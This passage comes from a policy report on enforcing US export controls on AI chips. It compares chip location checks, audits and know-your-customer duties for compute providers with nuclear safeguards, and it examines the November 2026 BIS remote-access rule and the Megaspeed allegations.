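Huang was due to face questions in Congress that week, which suggests that political pressure played a part. Nvidia gave no date for the requirement to begin.

Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is a much larger trial than any in the research literature. But even if each chip were three times as powerful as an H100, 100,000 of them would provide only about 1.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is more than twice what those 100,000 chips would provide.

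The new requirement covers the companies that Nvidia can most easily identify. It is less effective against a front company that buys servers from a reseller, never installs the software and ships everything to China. Nvidia could refuse to supply a neocloud whose chips stopped reporting, but it would have to notice and be willing to lose the sale. Outsiders could trust the system more easily if BIS received the results directly, including failed checks.

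### Who checks, how often and with what notice?

Signal-based checks are more like the seals and cameras used in nuclear safeguards than like inspections, because they run between visits and need no advance notice. The Act's other options are closer to inspections or to an operator's own reports, but many of the details are missing.

| Check | Who carries it out | How often | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
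| Nuclear inspection | IAEA inspectors | From yearly at small sites to continuously at the largest plants | Usually a day to a week, sometimes none |
| Nuclear seals and cameras | IAEA equipment, which inspectors review | Continuously | None |
| On-site audit under the Act | Left to Commerce | "Periodic" | Left to Commerce |
| Attestation under the Act | A company that controls the chips | "Periodic" | Not applicable |
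| Timed signal under the Act | A trusted server | Left to Commerce, but could be hourly | None |

Advance notice of an audit gives a dishonest company time to prepare. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could hide evidence before the auditors arrive. It could also borrow chips from another site to reach the expected count, or set out replicas, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. The IAEA reduces this risk by carrying out some routine inspections without warning. The Commerce Department could write a similar rule for chips, but American auditors would still need permission to enter a building in another country.

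Timed signals are good at catching chips borrowed from one site to be counted at another. A server can contact every site at the same moment, and a chip with a secure key can respond from only one of them. Frequent signals also make it harder to send a chip abroad and bring it back before the next audit.

Attestations are the weakest option by nuclear standards. The IAEA verifies an operator's figures, whereas Commerce could accept a company's statement without further checks. That may be reasonable for a large American cloud company that runs its own data centres and has a lot to lose, but much less so for a new company in a country where smugglers are active.

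The methods would work best together. Suppose a cloud company has 12,200 chips on its books, and 12,000 of them respond to a location check from the right area. An auditor could then concentrate on inspecting the 200 that did not respond, much as nuclear inspectors remeasure only the containers with broken seals. Without a visit, the auditor could not tell whether those 200 chips were spares in storage or already in China.

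## How would compute providers know who is using their chips?

A chip can pass every location check while a customer abroad rents it, so only the company that rents it out can know who is using it. US export rules long did not restrict such rentals. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its rules, and repeated the advice in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

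The most detailed proposal for closing the gap came from *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). It recommended that the US government require compute providers (companies that rent out AI chips over a network) to check their largest customers, much as banks do.

### The banking model

American banks must identify each customer and the people who ultimately own or control corporate customers. They must also check riskier customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network.

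The banks' record is mixed. For more than a decade after 1972, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, but so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people broke larger sums into smaller ones, which is called structuring. The system is also expensive. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022.

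### Egan and Heim's scheme

To keep costs down, Egan and Heim would cover only customers who use enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. They suggest starting at about the amount used for OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models had reached that level in 2023. The government would lower the threshold if algorithms became more efficient, and could raise it if society became better at handling the risks.

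Providers charge by the chip-hour, so they can work out the most computing a customer could have done without looking at the customer's data:

maximum operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so together they could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations (10,000 × 2.6 million × 10¹⁵). That is more than the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4. The actual total would be lower, because chips rarely run at full speed.

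Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off access for customers who reach it without passing the checks. They expect few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because most use either far less or far more, and anyone who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team.

The provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation, tax number and lists of directors. It would also identify everyone who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it, and check the answers against government registers. The customer would have to explain in general terms what the computing was for and whether anyone else would use it. The provider would then watch for changes, such as a customer who had asked for chips to run a finished model but seemed to be training a new one.

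Providers would record which customers they accepted and refused, and report any who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The profile might include companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. It might also include customers with unexplained funding, heavy data traffic to a country of concern, or a request for much more computing power than the best current models need.

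A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. It could carry out spot checks, fine providers, pay whistleblowers and order a provider to cut off a customer. Egan and Heim also wanted Commerce to require a licence before a provider sold computing above the threshold to a company on the Entity List.

They opposed a complete ban on renting to Chinese companies, which they thought would take business away from American providers and encourage China to build its own alternatives. They also argued that controls on access are more precise than controls on chip sales. Once a chip is in China, the United States cannot take it back or see how it is being used, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A provider knows how much each customer is using and can stop the service at any moment.

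That is an advantage only if the provider notices the problem before training ends, because nobody can recall a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded.

### Hard cases

A company that trains models in its own data centre has no provider to check it. Egan and Heim say large technology companies might monitor and record their own use, but they leave the details to later research and think the government would probably need new legal authority. This is a big omission, because some of the largest AI developers are also the largest owners of chips. A chip registry would suit these companies better.

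A Chinese developer could rent chips through a new shell company with an innocent name. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule due to start in January 2024, requiring companies to disclose their real owners to the Treasury, would make this harder. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had similar trouble with subsidiaries. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on the Entity List, then suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension to 10 January 2027.

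**Work split among providers.** A customer renting chips could easily attempt structuring by buying just under the threshold from each of several companies. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information, although American competition law might limit this. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, would let two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists, but it would not match two shell companies with different names owned by the same customer. The technical difficulty of splitting the work may be a better protection, because training a large model works best on one tightly connected cluster.

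American rules could push customers towards providers in other countries. Egan and Heim wanted allies to adopt the same standards, eventually through a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international rules on money laundering. The United States could press reluctant countries by withholding chips, but that threat is weaker now that neoclouds have spread through Southeast Asia than it was when American companies ran most of the world's large data centres.

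Compute providers promise not to look at customers' data, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes looking technically impossible. A provider therefore can't easily verify what a customer says about its plans. Egan and Heim would instead rely on chip-hours, the type of cluster and how its chips are connected.

Heim, Tim Fist, Egan and colleagues developed this last answer in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argue that providers can use information they mostly already have to estimate how much computing a job used and whether it was training a model or running one. Besides keeping records, providers could then verify what customers told them and enforce rules. But the information reveals little about what a model is for, and they consider the balance between confidentiality and oversight a critical challenge. They also consider international adoption essential, so their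 approach does not remove the problem of foreign providers.

### From executive order to export rule

The United States took a step towards know-your-customer rules for cloud computing in January 2021, when President Trump, on his last full day in office, ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The order was mainly meant to stop hackers from renting servers anonymously.

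President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rules would also require the companies' foreign resellers to verify customers' identities. A separate provision required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power, which partly covered developers who own their chips. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

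Commerce published its proposed cloud rule in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies to run a programme for identifying all their foreign customers, however small, and to certify it every year. Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The 2021 order survived, so the legal basis for identity checks remained, but without a final rule cloud companies had no duty to carry them out.

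The government eventually approached the problem through export controls. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they already needed a licence to supply advanced chips for companies headquartered in China, even outside China. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applied immediately and public comments came afterwards.

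The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre that gives significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS has used for chips since October 2023:

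TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bit length

The 2 is there because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip works with. An H100 can do about 495 trillion multiply-and-adds per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800, or about 760 H100s, which would cost around $24 million at $31,000 each.

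The BIS threshold measures speed, whereas Egan and Heim's measures total work. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s for a year without crossing the BIS threshold. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, they would do about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A company that rented 10,000 H100s for one day would do far less work but would be well over the BIS threshold.

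Structuring, or splitting an order to stay under a threshold, is a problem here as well. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several networked to work as a unified whole. A customer might therefore rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres without triggering the licence requirement.

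### How much of this is KYC?

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries. These are similar to the ownership checks that banks carry out. The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later starts supplying more than the threshold to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

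In US export law, "knowledge" of a fact includes awareness that it is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if someone deliberately avoided finding out, so exporters cannot protect themselves by asking no questions.

But the rule is narrower than Egan and Heim's scheme. It is meant to establish whether a transaction needs a licence, and its summary mentions reporting only as a condition of one exemption. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, but exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if the exporter reports the transaction. The government would learn from these reports where some chips went, but not who rented them.

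| | Egan and Heim | Proposed rule, January 2024 | BIS rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Compute providers | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres |
| Customers of concern | Anyone above the threshold | All foreign customers | Companies based in, or with a parent in, Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
| Threshold | Total operations, at about the level of GPT-4 | None for identity checks | 12,000,000 TPP |
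| Main reports | High-risk customers | Foreign training of certain large models | Licence applications and exempt exports |

The rule also appears to miss Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. And it exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. A Chinese social media company could therefore say it was renting chips for recommendations but use them to train a language model, and the privacy problem might make it hard for the provider to tell.

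BIS wrote a more explicit know-your-customer (KYC) duty into its January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese buyer must run its own KYC checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The weakness is that the United States is relying on the company it is worried about to screen the users.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how difficult these checks can be. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that it started in 2015 as 7Road International, a name it shared with a Chinese games company. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports that Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, helped arrange $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips. That sum would buy about 500 times as many H100s as the new rule's threshold.

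One allegation is that some of the chips went to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports a separate allegation that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to chips elsewhere.

US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In 2025, Nvidia asked the company for its sales records and put it on a "no sell" list. American and Singaporean officials also inspected the company that year and interviewed Alice Huang. Singapore's police found no offence at the time, but warned her and barred her from returning to the country. Investigations continue.

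Megaspeed denies breaking export rules. In December 2025, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it within six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to a statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). But in November 2026, it announced an investigation of its own export practices, as reported in The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

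Nvidia says it investigated and "debunked" the diversion claims in 2025, which seems hard to reconcile with the "no sell" decision that year. CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026) reports that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee made that accusation after lawmakers questioned Huang in private.

If chips went to China, a registry, location checks and a surprise count of serial numbers should have detected this. They would not have detected the alleged rentals, for which inspectors would have needed Megaspeed's contracts, payment records and usage logs. Even these records might not have revealed an offence, because renting was generally legal before the November rule. BIS now argues that some earlier arrangements were unlawful, but Morrison Foerster calls its legal claims contestable.

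The earliest warning should have come from Nvidia and the server makers checking Megaspeed itself before they sold it anything. They would have had to ask who really controlled the company, and the answer might not have been reliable. Singapore says Alice Huang downplayed her role, while Megaspeed says she has had none since August 2025, according to *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026). A form filled in by the customer would not have established who was in control unless somebody compared it with bank records, emails or the accounts of other staff.

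The case also exposes a weakness in making providers responsible for KYC, which can catch dishonest customers only if the provider is honest. If the provider is the suspect, the government has to audit it, and needs local help to do so in Singapore or Malaysia.

### Why nuclear inspectors do not need KYC

Nuclear accounts track material rather than customers. This works even though the nuclear industry, like compute providers, rents out capacity. Power companies commonly send natural uranium to an enrichment plant, pay for the enrichment and receive enriched uranium back. The IAEA does not need a file on each customer because the plant's output is itself nuclear material, which the plant records as a removal and the next owner records as a receipt.

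A customer can rent chips, train an AI model on them and send copies of the model anywhere without any chip leaving the data centre. A nuclear-style material balance could therefore show no missing chips every year, even if the data centre were training models for the companies the controls are meant to stop. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are intended to address this by having providers check customers before the work begins.

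An auditor could account for chip-hours in the way nuclear inspectors account for material. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If customers are billed for 6.1 million and another 0.9 million are lost to idle time and maintenance, 200,000 chip-hours are unexplained, equivalent to about 280 chips running all month. This check could expose a customer missing from the billing records, but not one paying under a false name.

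The closest nuclear safeguards are the IAEA's checks for misuse of a declared plant. An enrichment plant licensed to make reactor fuel could make weapons-grade uranium instead, so inspectors check how the plant is used as well as what material it holds. They verify its design, visit at short notice and take samples to see how highly it has enriched uranium. The equivalent for chips would be checking what a data centre is computing, which is much harder without exposing customers' secrets.

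Nuclear export licensing is more like know-your-customer rules. Under the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members include most of the main exporting countries, a supplier asks the receiving government to promise peaceful use and to impose conditions on any resale. The November rule's licence for a change of customers has a similar purpose, but the duty falls on a company, and its government makes no promise.

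The nearest American equivalent for data centres is a programme that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in 2024. It lets trusted operators abroad receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, provided they meet certain conditions and accept visits from US officials. As of August 2026, the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile also required some operators to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, compared with about two weeks for plutonium exports. The 60-day requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the end of Biden's term, which BIS never enforced and formally rescinded in November.
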